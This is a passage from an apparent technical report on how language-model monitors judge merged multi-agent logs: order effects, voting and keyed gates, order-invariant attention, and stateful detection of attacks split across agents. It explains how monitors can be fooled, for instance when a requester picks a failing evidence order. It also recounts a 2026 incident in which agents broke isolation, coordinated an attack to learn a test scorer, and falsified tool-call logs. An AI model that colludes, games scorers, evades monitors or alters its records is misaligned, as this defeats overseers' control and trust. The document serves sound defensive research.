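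A monitor looking for a leak relies on a few connected events rather than a count of 2,000 independent ones, so its accuracy might differ much less between orders. The experiment most closely resembles questions about a whole run, such as whether most of twenty agents' changes belonged to their task. Its result on random orders is still useful for designing a test. Accuracy was often higher on shuffled items than when the majority items were last or in the middle, so a test that used only random shuffles would have missed the worst cases.

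If a monitor fails on a share *q* of the equivalent interleavings, then *m* uniform draws miss all the failing ones with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. With *q* = 5%, that probability is about 60% for ten draws, and it takes 59 draws to bring it below 5%. Someone who controls the order can search for a failing interleaving instead of drawing at random.

A builder can improve the odds by adding a few extreme orders. In the six-event run with a known leak, there are three natural choices:

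| Order | Position of the leak |
|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, c2 | As early as possible |
| c1, c2, a1, a2, b1, b2 | As late as possible |
| a1, a2, c1, c2, b1, b2 | C's work separates the write from the read |

In a long log, the builder can also put the suspicious events in the middle. None of these orders is certain to be the worst, so the lowest accuracy in the test is an upper limit on the monitor's accuracy against a determined attacker.

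### Detection or a habit of flagging

A monitor can do well on all these stability measures without distinguishing logs that contain leaks from logs that don't. A monitor that flags nearly every log will rarely change its verdict and will catch nearly every leak. Mohammadi's experiment includes such a judge and a simple way to identify it.

He started with correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent that uses seven tools to look up orders, check policies and issue refunds. He then made a single change to a run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replayed it. Each of the resulting 300 faulty runs has a clean parent, the run that it was made from. For a faulty run *f* with parent *p*, let *y* be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. Paired discrimination is

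Δ = average of *y*(*f*) − *y*(*p*) over all pairs

Δ is 1 when a judge flags every faulty run and no clean one, and close to 0 when its flags are unrelated to the faults, however many faults it flags.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Same model, reads every step and checks each one | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
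| 8-billion-parameter model, reads every step and checks each one | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Because it flagged nearly every run, its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, would look excellent in a report that left out the clean runs. Its verdicts would also probably look almost completely unaffected by order in a test that measured only the effect of order.

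The judge that read only the reply could not detect four of the six kinds of fault, because they left the reply unchanged from the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. These percentages reflect how often it flagged similar replies in clean runs. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly passed certain cases to a human. Faults that Mohammadi could insert only into refunds therefore seemed easier to detect.

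A test of order requires pairing each harmful log with a clean twin that can appear in the same order. In the six-event run, the twin could have A read a public price list instead of the customer file, with everything else unchanged. The builder then shows the monitor both logs in each of the 15 interleavings and calculates Δ for each order. Comparing Δ across orders separates two effects that can't be distinguished by recall alone. If recall rises when C's events come first, but the monitor also flags more of the clean twins, the order has made it flag more logs without helping it detect leaks. If Δ falls, the order has made the leak harder to recognize.

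The price-list twin can't show whether the monitor responds to a swap that matters, so the builder also needs the clean version in which B reads the notes before A writes its summary.

### A test on concurrent agents

No published test appears to give a language-model monitor several equivalent interleavings of a multi-agent log. In one of the closest experiments, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reordered independent facts in 19 science problems, reworded the problems in other ways, and used an unchanged copy as the baseline. Across all the changes, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave stable answers 79.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, so a larger model isn't necessarily more stable. However, the experiment tested problem solving rather than monitoring. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes nine ways to damage an agent's log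 to test a judge, such as swapping tool names or removing a step. None reorders events, and the paper reports results only for judges of ordinary text.

A direct test could begin with 100 runs in which several agents worked at once, in an environment that logs every read and write with its version number. The graph and recorded order that Luan and colleagues store for each run are enough to generate other orders, and the recorded order can be the one shown to the monitor repeatedly. Each run would have three versions: one with a harm that requires two agents, one with harmless data in the same places, and one in which the agents act in an order that prevents the harm.

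| What the monitor reads, for each version | Calls | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded order, repeated unchanged | 10 | Floor |
| Interleavings drawn uniformly from those equivalent to it | 10 | Influence, split verdicts and their direction |
| Harm early, harm late, and harm spread out | 3 | Accuracy under bad orders |

In the harmless versions, the three extreme orders would put the corresponding events in the same places as far as the dependencies allow. The test needs 23 calls for each of 300 logs, or 6,900 calls per monitor. If each log has 50,000 tokens, the monitor would have to read 345 million tokens, so it makes sense to start with a smaller trial with four orders and four repeats. Giving the same monitor the event list with "depends on" fields would also test whether stating the dependencies lowers the influence of order.

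The test also needs a control with a known result, such as an order-invariant program built by the method in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*. If its verdict changes during the test, the program, the sampling code or the dependency list has a fault, which the builder has to fix before drawing conclusions about the language model.

When calculating the uncertainty, the builder should treat the 100 original runs as the sample, not the 6,900 calls, because ten orders of one run give a lot of information about that run but little about others. A hundred runs are enough to detect the kind of effect that Bounite and Iklassov saw in most of their judges, but too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, yet the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still reached 3.6%. At that rate, only about 55% of its flags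 would be correct if 5% of real runs were faulty.

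## Combining verdicts from several orders

If a monitor's verdict depends on the order of the lines, the builder can still use the monitor by showing it the same run in several orders and combining the verdicts. How well this works depends on the combining rule and on whether all the orders describe the same run.

### Averaging over equivalent interleavings

Let *E* be the set of all interleavings equivalent to the one in the log, and let *s*(*x*) be the monitor's expected suspicion score on interleaving *x*. The average over the class is

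*S* = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ *s*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every *x* in *E*. Whichever member of *E* the log file happens to contain, the builder recovers the same set and gets the same *S*. The averaged monitor is therefore order-invariant, however strongly the original monitor reacts to order. It can still be wrong. In the six-event run with a known leak, a monitor that flags 6 of the 15 equivalent interleavings has an average of 0.4, so with a threshold of one half it clears the run every time.

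Most classes contain too many orders to average over all of them. The mean of *m* random draws has a standard deviation of σ/√*m*, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across orders, so halving the error takes four times as many calls. If a monitor flags 40% of a long log's equivalent orders, a majority vote over all of them would clear the log, but a vote over 5 random orders would flag it 32% of the time, a vote over 25 would flag it 15% of the time, and a vote over 101 would still flag it about 2% of the time. Two people who each draw 5 orders would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time.

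*Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) measured how much results still depend on order after such averaging. A language model chose among several candidate database queries. When the method combined the model's choices over random shuffles of the whole list, different starting orders led to the same choice only 23.04% of the time, compared with 12.58% for random picks. Shuffling in groups and adding a tie-break raised this to 33.17%, and the choice was both consistent and correct in 22.63% of cases. A monitor that only flags or clears has just two possible verdicts, so its figures would probably be better.

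Using a fixed subset of orders doesn't guarantee a verdict that is independent of order either. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, point out that a vote over all *k*! orders of *k* answer options is invariant to their order, but a vote over only the *k* rotations may not be.

Rates over a whole test set settle much faster than the verdict on one log, because the random differences partly cancel. Bounite and Iklassov show that if the orders are drawn independently and the cases vary independently, the variance of the average rate is

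*Ī* / (2*NK*)

where *Ī* is the share of cases on which two random orders disagree, *N* is the number of cases and *K* is the number of orders. In their tests of Llama-3.1-8B under attack, two orders disagreed on 13.6% of 400 cases. The attack's success rate then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points with one order and 0.5 with eight. Eight orders are thus enough for a fairly precise detection rate, but they may not settle a close verdict on a single log.

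Averaging also works when a monitor ranks items, such as twenty agents by how suspicious they look. *Found in the Middle* (2023) shuffles the list in the prompt several times and collects a ranking each time. It then computes the ranking with the smallest total distance to the collected ones, measuring distance as the number of pairs two rankings put in opposite order.

### Missed harm, false alarms and cost

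Suppose a monitor flags a harmless run in 5% of orders and misses a harmful run in 20%, and that its errors in different orders are independent. With five orders, the common combining rules give these results:

| Rule | Harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs cleared | Abstentions, harmless / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 5% | 20% | None |
| Mean score, same threshold | 0.01% | 3.0% | None |
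| Majority | 0.1% | 5.8% | None |
| Flag if any order is flagged | 22.6% | 0.03% | None |
| Decide only if all five agree | Below 0.001% | 0.03% | 22.6% / 67.2% |

The 22.6% is 1 − 0.95⁵, the chance that at least one of five harmless readings raises an alarm. The row for the mean also assumes that scores follow a bell curve across orders. The mean beats the majority here because it uses how far each score lies from the threshold, which the majority ignores. However, the mean needs well-behaved scores, and if a monitor outputs only 0 or 1, averaging has no advantage over counting votes.

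"Any" and unanimity clear the same runs, those that no order flagged. "Any" flags all the others, while unanimity flags only the runs that every order flagged and sends the remainder to a human. Among 10,000 runs of which 100 are harmful, "any" flags about 2,240 harmless runs. Unanimity flags almost no harmless runs but sends about 2,300 runs to a human, including 67 of the harmful ones. The majority rule would raise 11 false alarms and miss 6 harmful runs. With these numbers, "any" is better than the majority rule only if missing a harmful run is at least 390 times as bad as a false alarm.

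The mean always takes all five calls, but the other rules can often stop early. A majority is certain once three verdicts match, which takes 3.2 calls on average for a harmless run. The "any" rule can stop at the first flag and the unanimity rule at the first disagreement, but harmless runs rarely produce either, so both still average about 4.5 calls.

### Correlated errors

Independence is a generous assumption, because the monitor reads the same events every time. If an innocent backup to an outside server looks like theft, it probably looks like theft in most orders. Here are three ways in which a monitor could have a false-alarm rate of 5% per order:

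| Harmless logs | Majority of five | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every log is flagged in 5% of its orders | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| One log in ten is flagged in half of its orders, the others never | 5% | 9.7% |
| One log in twenty is flagged in every order, the others never | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes "any" look better on false alarms, but it removes the benefit of the majority vote. It also removes the main advantage of "any", since a harmful run that the monitor misses in every order stays missed. For mean scores, if the errors in any two orders have correlation ρ, then *m* orders are worth

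*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five orders are worth 1.7, and no number of orders is worth more than 2.

The effects of order can cluster strongly on certain proposals, as they did for Bounite and Iklassov's judges. As the previous section reported, Qwen3.8-27B made different decisions 7% of the time when shown the same evidence in two random orders. If every proposal had the same small chance of an unusual decision, two separate majority votes, each over three orders, would disagree on only about 0.8% of proposals. The measured rate was 5%, because all the disagreement came from the 17% of proposals on which the judge's decision varied with the order.

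Voting can also make answers consistent without making them more accurate. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested three small models that read images and text. They reordered answer options, images, examples and other parts of the prompt in eight test settings, and took a majority vote over every possible order. The vote gave the same answer to a question whatever the starting order, but its accuracy differed from the average for a single order by only −0.5 to +0.9 percentage points. A builder can therefore expect voting to remove a monitor's dependence on order, but not to correct its errors about what the agents did.

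### Orders that describe different runs

Everything so far concerns equivalent interleavings, where disagreement between verdicts is noise and averaging reduces it. If the log doesn't settle an important ordering, the interleavings fall into several equivalence classes. A good monitor *should* give different classes different verdicts, so averaging across them loses information.

In the six-event run without the text of b1, a perfect monitor flags the 15 interleavings with a leak and clears the other 75. A majority vote over all 90 gives a verdict of "safe", although customer data may have left the company. The mean verdict is 15/90, or about 0.17, which is easy to mistake for a low probability of a leak. Suppose A had read ten more files, all unrelated to B, before writing its summary. The two agents' events would then have 91 possible interleavings, only one of which puts the write before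 B's read. The mean would fall from 1/6 to 1/91 because A's log was longer, even if a leak were just as likely.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the leak. The chance that *m* uniform draws from the 90 interleavings all miss it is (5/6)^*m*, so it takes 17 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a leaking sequence. With A's ten extra events, it takes 272 draws. If the builder constructs one representative of each class, two transcripts are enough in both cases.

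For a monitor that makes mistakes, the builder can combine the two ideas:

1. List the dependent pairs whose order the log leaves open, and work out the possible classes.
2. Draw several interleavings from each class, uniformly if possible.
3. Average the scores, or take a majority vote, within each class.
4. Report the classes' verdicts side by side. If every class is flagged, the harm is definite as far as the monitor can tell, and if only some are, it is possible.

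Suppose the monitor flags four of five orders in the leaking class and one of five in the harmless class. Pooling them gives five flags out of ten, the same as for a monitor whose verdicts on an ordinary log are evenly split. Keeping the classes apart shows that the monitor usually finds a leak if A wrote first and usually finds none if B read first. The developer then knows to look for evidence of which happened first.

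With independent evidence about the order, the builder can weight each class by its probability. For example, records of earlier runs might show that A finishes before B starts 90% of the time. If that class has an average of 0.8 and the other has an average of 0.2, the weighted score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The number of interleavings in a class isn't evidence of how probable the class is.

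Checking every class takes many calls when many pairs are open. Ten open pairs can produce 1,024 classes, or 5,120 calls at five orders per class. Checking more classes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a majority of five wrongly flags a harmless class 0.1% of the time, and errors in different classes are independent, the monitor will flag at least one of 1,024 harmless classes in about 64% of runs. The builder should therefore expand only the open pairs whose order could determine whether there was harm, such as a2 and b1, and mark the others in the text as "order unknown".

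### The keyed voting gate

A monitor that approves actions before they happen has an additional problem, because whoever requests the action may also control the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov's remedy, which they call a stripped gate, works as follows:

1. The gate draws *K* secret keys once and keeps them.
2. For each request, it arranges the evidence in *K* keyed orders, one per key.
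3. It shows each version to the judge, which answers "allow", "block" or "ask the user".
4. If at least a chosen share of the answers agree, the gate returns that answer.
5. Otherwise it abstains, and the action goes to a human or is denied.

The same evidence produces the same *K* versions regardless of the order in which it is submitted, so a deterministic judge gives the same decision. If the judge's answers vary between identical calls, only the probability of each decision stays the same, so the gate should store its first decision and return it when somebody resubmits the request. The case ID used in the keyed order has to come from the content of the request, because a requester who could choose the ID could get new shuffles by changing it.

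To test the gate, Bounite and Iklassov reused the judges' recorded answers on the 98 customer-service proposals described earlier. For each proposal, they drew two separate sets of orders 500 times and compared the resulting decisions. A contradiction means that both sets led to a decision and the decisions differed. The table gives the rate of contradictions under each rule, followed by the rate of abstentions:

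| Judge | Contradictions: one order | Contradictions: majority of three | Contradictions: all three agree | Contradictions: all five agree | Abstentions: majority of three | Abstentions: all three agree | Abstentions: all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | Not tested | 0% | 5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 11% | Not tested |
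| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 57% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 57% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 1% | 0% | 10% | 65% | 80% |

Requiring the verdicts from three orders to agree nearly eliminated contradictions, but the weaker judges then abstained on 38% to 65% of proposals. Going from three orders to five improved consistency very little and led to many more abstentions.

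A builder can predict the abstention rate for three orders from the disagreement between two, without building the gate. If a judge gives one of two answers with probability *p* and the other with 1 − *p*, two orders disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three orders fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). The abstention rate is therefore 1.5 times the disagreement rate, or slightly less if the judge uses a third answer. For Gemma-3-27B, the predicted rate was 39% and the measured rate was 38%. Even at a 10% abstention rate, twenty subagents with 50 checked actions each would send about 100 requests to a human.

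In a live test with Llama-3.1-8B, the gate gave the same decision on each of 98 proposals when it arrived in two different orders, whereas the judge without the gate changed its decision on 41. Decisions made with a second set of three keys contradicted those made with the first on 3 proposals. The gate abstained on 49.5% of the requests.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake in every order passes the gate without an abstention. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge, which flagged 397 of 400 runs, would probably have given the same verdict in every order on nearly all of them.

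An alternative is to sort the evidence into a standard order by a fixed rule and ask the judge once. This also prevents the requester from choosing the order, and it uses a third as many calls. But the decision under the standard order differed from the majority decision across random orders for 2% to 48% of proposals, depending on the judge, and a single call isn't enough to detect when this happens.

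For a merged log, the gate needs to use keyed orders that respect the log's recorded constraints and take a separate vote for each equivalence class. Agreement between randomly chosen orders doesn't prove that an undetermined order was harmless. If the gate drew three uniform orders from all 90 interleavings of the six-event run, then 58% of the time a perfect monitor would see no leak in any of them, and the gate would report unanimous agreement that the run was safe. The keyed tie-breaking rule from the section on layouts lowers this figure to 30%, because it puts a2 above b1 in a third of draws instead of a sixth.

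### Language models that ignore the order of blocks

Voting uses only the monitor's outputs. A builder with access to the model's internals can instead remove the model's dependence on order, so the monitor has to read the log only once.

In each layer of a language model, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The order of the text affects this update in two ways. Each token has a position number that affects the weights, and a causal mask lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) explains that rearranging a list of options changes both, even when the decision to be made stays the same. Removing only the position numbers doesn't hide the order, because a model can still infer it from the causal mask.

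McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change the position numbers and the attention pattern without retraining the model. Every block in an unordered set starts from the same position number, and tokens in one block can't attend to tokens in another. Text after the set, such as the question, can attend to all the blocks. Swapping two blocks doesn't change the position numbers or what each token can attend to, so the output has to stay the same. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected some loss of quality, because the model processes each block with less information and wasn't trained on such input. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses this by training models on prompts in the new format.

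Egressy and Stühmer use a similar design in Set-LLM and also train the model for it. They explain why the blocks need to be separated if attention within each block runs in both directions. For example, one statement might be that a person finds Paris great, and another that a person finds London awful. If "great" and "awful" have the same position number and every token can see every other, the model can't tell which word belongs to which city. In an agent log, the model could similarly confuse which agent read the customer file.

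On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B answered 55.20% of questions correctly on average across different orders of the answer options, but only 23.72% correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 57.76% on both measures. In 16 of 20 comparisons across five models and four sets of questions, a single reading by Set-LLM with extra training scored higher than a majority vote over many orders.

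#### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect by testing LLaVA-1.5-7B on 75 questions, presenting each question's four answers in all 24 orders. The original model gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. Shared position numbers and separated blocks raised this to 93% in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The figure reached 100% when they also used 32-bit numbers, or when they kept 16 bits but ran the attention calculations in a fixed order. Using 32-bit numbers in the original model didn't help, since most of its dependence on order came from the positions and the mask.

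*DeciForm* (2026) likewise adds a fixed order of computation to its separated blocks, because the proof doesn't cover rounding. The separation also has to hold in every layer, since a single layer that lets information pass between blocks breaks the guarantee.

The model in Cheng and colleagues' test was perfectly consistent but answered only 38.67% of the questions correctly, about the same as the original model's average.

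#### What the blocks lose

Separating the blocks is a serious drawback for a monitor that looks for harm involving several agents. If A's and B's logs are separate blocks, the model processes B's email without access to A's summary and can connect the two only when it processes the question at the end.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that attention between blocks matters. When the two blocks were an image and a question about it, blocking attention between them lowered average accuracy by 6.5 to 23.5 percentage points. Allowing attention in both directions, while keeping the shared position numbers, improved accuracy in five of six comparisons and recovered 10.7 points of the average 15.9-point loss. This version is also order-invariant in exact arithmetic, because each block can attend to the other whichever comes first. The order of tokens within each block still counts, which helps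 the model distinguish the blocks.

They then trained a small set of additional attention weights to reproduce the original model's answers. Across all three models and eight settings, the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose from 53.3% to 65.6%, and average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.2%. For two of the three models, one reading with this method was more accurate than a majority vote over 2 to 24 orders, and for the third it was slightly less accurate. All three models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the models that companies use as monitors.

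Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, introduced PINE, a method that allows attention in both directions between the documents in a prompt and needs no training. For each document, PINE calculates the attention to every other document without position numbers, then gives the documents with the highest scores the closest positions. These scores don't depend on the input order, so the new positions don't either. When models judged which of two pieces of reasoning was better, PINE raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

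#### Using these methods on a log

A simple application is to divide the log into blocks of events with no dependencies between blocks, and treat the blocks as a set. In the six-event run with a known leak, the chain a1, a2, b1, b2 would be one block and C's two events another. The monitor could then follow the leak within its block, and C's work would come neither before nor after it. This works less well when most agents share something, because nearly the whole log then ends up in one block.

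The same proof suggests a finer method, in which each event's tokens could attend only to the events that must come before it in the graph, and its position numbers could start where its latest predecessor ends. If every event has ten tokens, a1 and c1 both start at 0, a2 and c2 at 10, b1 at 20, b2 at 30, and the question at 40. All 15 equivalent interleavings give the same position numbers and attention mask, so in exact arithmetic the verdict can't change. This extends the published methods, which treat blocks as an unordered set. A model would probably need training to read such input well.

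An edge list is another natural candidate, since the order of its lines has no meaning. Egressy and Stühmer suggest that their method could apply to graphs written this way, although they tested it only on multiple-choice questions. The method would make the 17,280 ways of writing the six-event graph equivalent to the model, provided that the event IDs don't reveal the order of the log.

All these methods require control over a model's attention and position numbers. A builder can get that with an open-weight model but usually not with one available only through an API. With an API model, the builder still has to choose between having it read one canonical order and paying for it to read several keyed ones.

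## Finding coordination that is spread across agents

The voting rules in the previous section combine several readings of the same events. A builder might apply them across agents by having the monitor read A's, B's and C's logs one at a time, as Inspect Scout does, and then combining the three verdicts. This works if at least one log looks suspicious by itself, but in the six-event run there may be no such log.

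### Why separate verdicts are not enough

Suppose the agents have three notes files instead of one. A writes its summary of customer data to one file. B starts after A has finished, reads one of the three files and emails its contents to an outside address. The logs contain the file names but not the text, so they show a leak only if both agents used the same file.

A's log has three possible versions, but a monitor that answers "flag" or "clear" has only two possible verdicts. If the monitor always gives the same log the same verdict, at least two of the versions must share one. Suppose these are the version in which A wrote to file 1 and the version in which it wrote to file 2, and suppose B reads file 1. Data leaks in the first case but not in the second. Each agent's log gets the same verdict in both cases, so any rule that combines the verdicts gives the same answer in both, and one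 of those answers is wrong. This is true of a majority vote, "flag if any log is flagged" and a rule learned from examples.

A suspicion score has more possible values, so a rule could in theory work out the file name from the score. The usual rules, such as the mean or the maximum, can't do this because a higher score never lowers their result. Suppose A's log scores at least as high with file 1 as with file 2. A correct rule must flag a run where both agents used file 2. If A had used file 1 instead, its score would be no lower and B's would be unchanged, so the rule would flag that run too, although nothing leaked. If A's log scores higher with file 2, the same argument works with the files swapped.

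The way out is to pass on more than a verdict. If each reading also returns the names of the files, a simple program can compare them. *Magnet* (2026) does something similar for one user's separate conversations with a model. For each conversation *j*, it makes a list *v*ⱼ of yes-or-no entries that record which capabilities the user gained. It then merges the lists with "or":

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₖ

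An entry in *V* is "yes" if it is "yes" for at least one conversation, so the order of the conversations doesn't matter. For the six-event run, A's list might include "has customer data" and B's "can email outside addresses", and the merged list would include both. But it would also include both if B had read the notes before A wrote to them, or if the two agents had never used the same file. Such a list can therefore show that a leak was possible, but not that it happened.

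### Who brought the parts together

Harm can be spread across agents in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

If the agents coordinate deliberately, they have to communicate, so a monitor can look for messages between them and for reasoning about a shared plan. Before accusing an agent of taking part, the monitor should find such a message in the causal past of the agent's action.

Alternatively, an outside person may divide a harmful task into parts and give each part to a different agent. None of the agents needs to know the purpose, or even that the others exist. If the person carries results from one agent to the next, the logs don't record that step, so the happens-before graph has no edges between the agents and their events look concurrent and unrelated. A monitor has to connect the parts by what they have in common, such as the same target.

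The third possibility is an accident. A needs to share its findings, B has to send a report, and neither means to leak anything. The evidence is the flow of data from a2 to b1, and a search for a conspiracy would find nothing. The remedy for an accident is to change B's permissions, whereas a person who divides up attacks may need to lose access altogether.

### Gathering weak signals as they arrive

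Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for tasks that an outside person has divided. They found that a standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught attacks spread over several accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor is stateful, meaning that it keeps information from earlier requests. It handles each new request in five steps:

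1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding.
3. A program compares the embedding with the centres of the existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all users. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
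4. The program stores the request and its score with the cluster and removes duplicates.
5. If the request's own score is fairly high, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the request along with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

The sum in step 5 lets several moderately suspicious requests trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Most requests never reach the language model, which reduces computation. Comparing a request with *M* cluster centres takes time proportional to *M*, while reclustering all *N* earlier transcripts for every request would take time proportional to *N*². For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor.

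Brown and colleagues hid attacks in a stream of harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
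| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At equal false-alarm rates, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks in the larger stream, and at equal detection rates it roughly halved the false alarms. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, partly because it missed fewer of them and the measure counts a missed attack as detected at the very end.

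False alarms are still a problem. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, and 4.30% means refusing about 1,170. Both are more than the total number of harmful conversations. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might do better.

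Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked successive versions of it for two months and exposed two weaknesses. Related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the final version considers a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries.

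With the stored information, the monitor in these tests flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens. The pattern also held for ordinary attempts to talk a model into misbehaving, because attackers reused variants of the same text in several sessions.

This design has drawbacks for the six-event run. The language model receives the entries in order of suspicion, each with a score, a session ID and a shortened piece of the conversation. That order doesn't depend on how the entries arrived, but it also hides whether A wrote before B read. Because clusters group similar text, a summary of a customer file and an email about some notes could easily end up in different ones. The clusters can also depend on the order in which requests arrive, since each new request can move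 a cluster's centre and change where the next one goes.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of deliberate coordination is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found each other on an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

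Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

A monitor reading one transcript at a time could have flagged many of the agents, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing something outside their task. But finding out how the agents worked together required combining the transcripts. For example, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of this work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received a task that could be traced back to that agent.

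#### Assembling the records

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of them were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

Choosing the transcripts was harder. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators and OpenAI traced random messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that this set covered only about 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then traced 93 of another 100 random messages to the exact actions that wrote them. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts contains a little over 90% of the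 agents' activity on the board.

The second set was also four times as large, so the difference isn't due only to the method. Still, searching by shared channel has a clear advantage here because it includes agents whose own actions look harmless. But someone must already know about the channel, and the investigators found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

#### Matching writes to reads

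A message was hard to understand without knowing what its writer and its readers were doing at the time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through the transcripts in pieces and list the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each piece. They then used identifiers in the messages to match writes with reads. Each match is the same kind of edge as the one from a2 to b1. The resulting collection has about 110,000 messages, probably more than the agents sent, partly because it includes failed attempts to post.

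The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date. They spaced the actions evenly between two such moments. To test the method, they removed about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also drew more heavily on stretches of transcript with many known times.

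Such estimates are good enough for a chart of activity by hour, but they can't settle the order of two events seconds apart. A matched write and read is better evidence of that order. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong or the event was misclassified.

#### Reading with a model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that the work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to rely on the model's conclusions.

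The investigators give three reasons for caution. First, the model made errors. One analysis agent missed a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Second, the model was biased. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could make deceptive behaviour sound innocent. Third, the model might have misled the investigators on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, so they were using a model to examine its own conduct. They noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have. This is a reason for a builder to use a different model for at least part of the analysis.

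#### Altered and missing records

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognize, but a successful alteration could be invisible in the transcript. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and some seem to end too early.

Falsified log entries can add false edges to the graph, whereas unlogged channels cause missing edges. If B's log contains a made-up read of the notes, for example, a matching call ID doesn't help because the call itself is misrecorded. A builder can check the agent's log against a record the agent can't change, such as the file server's own list of reads.

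### Selecting what to read together

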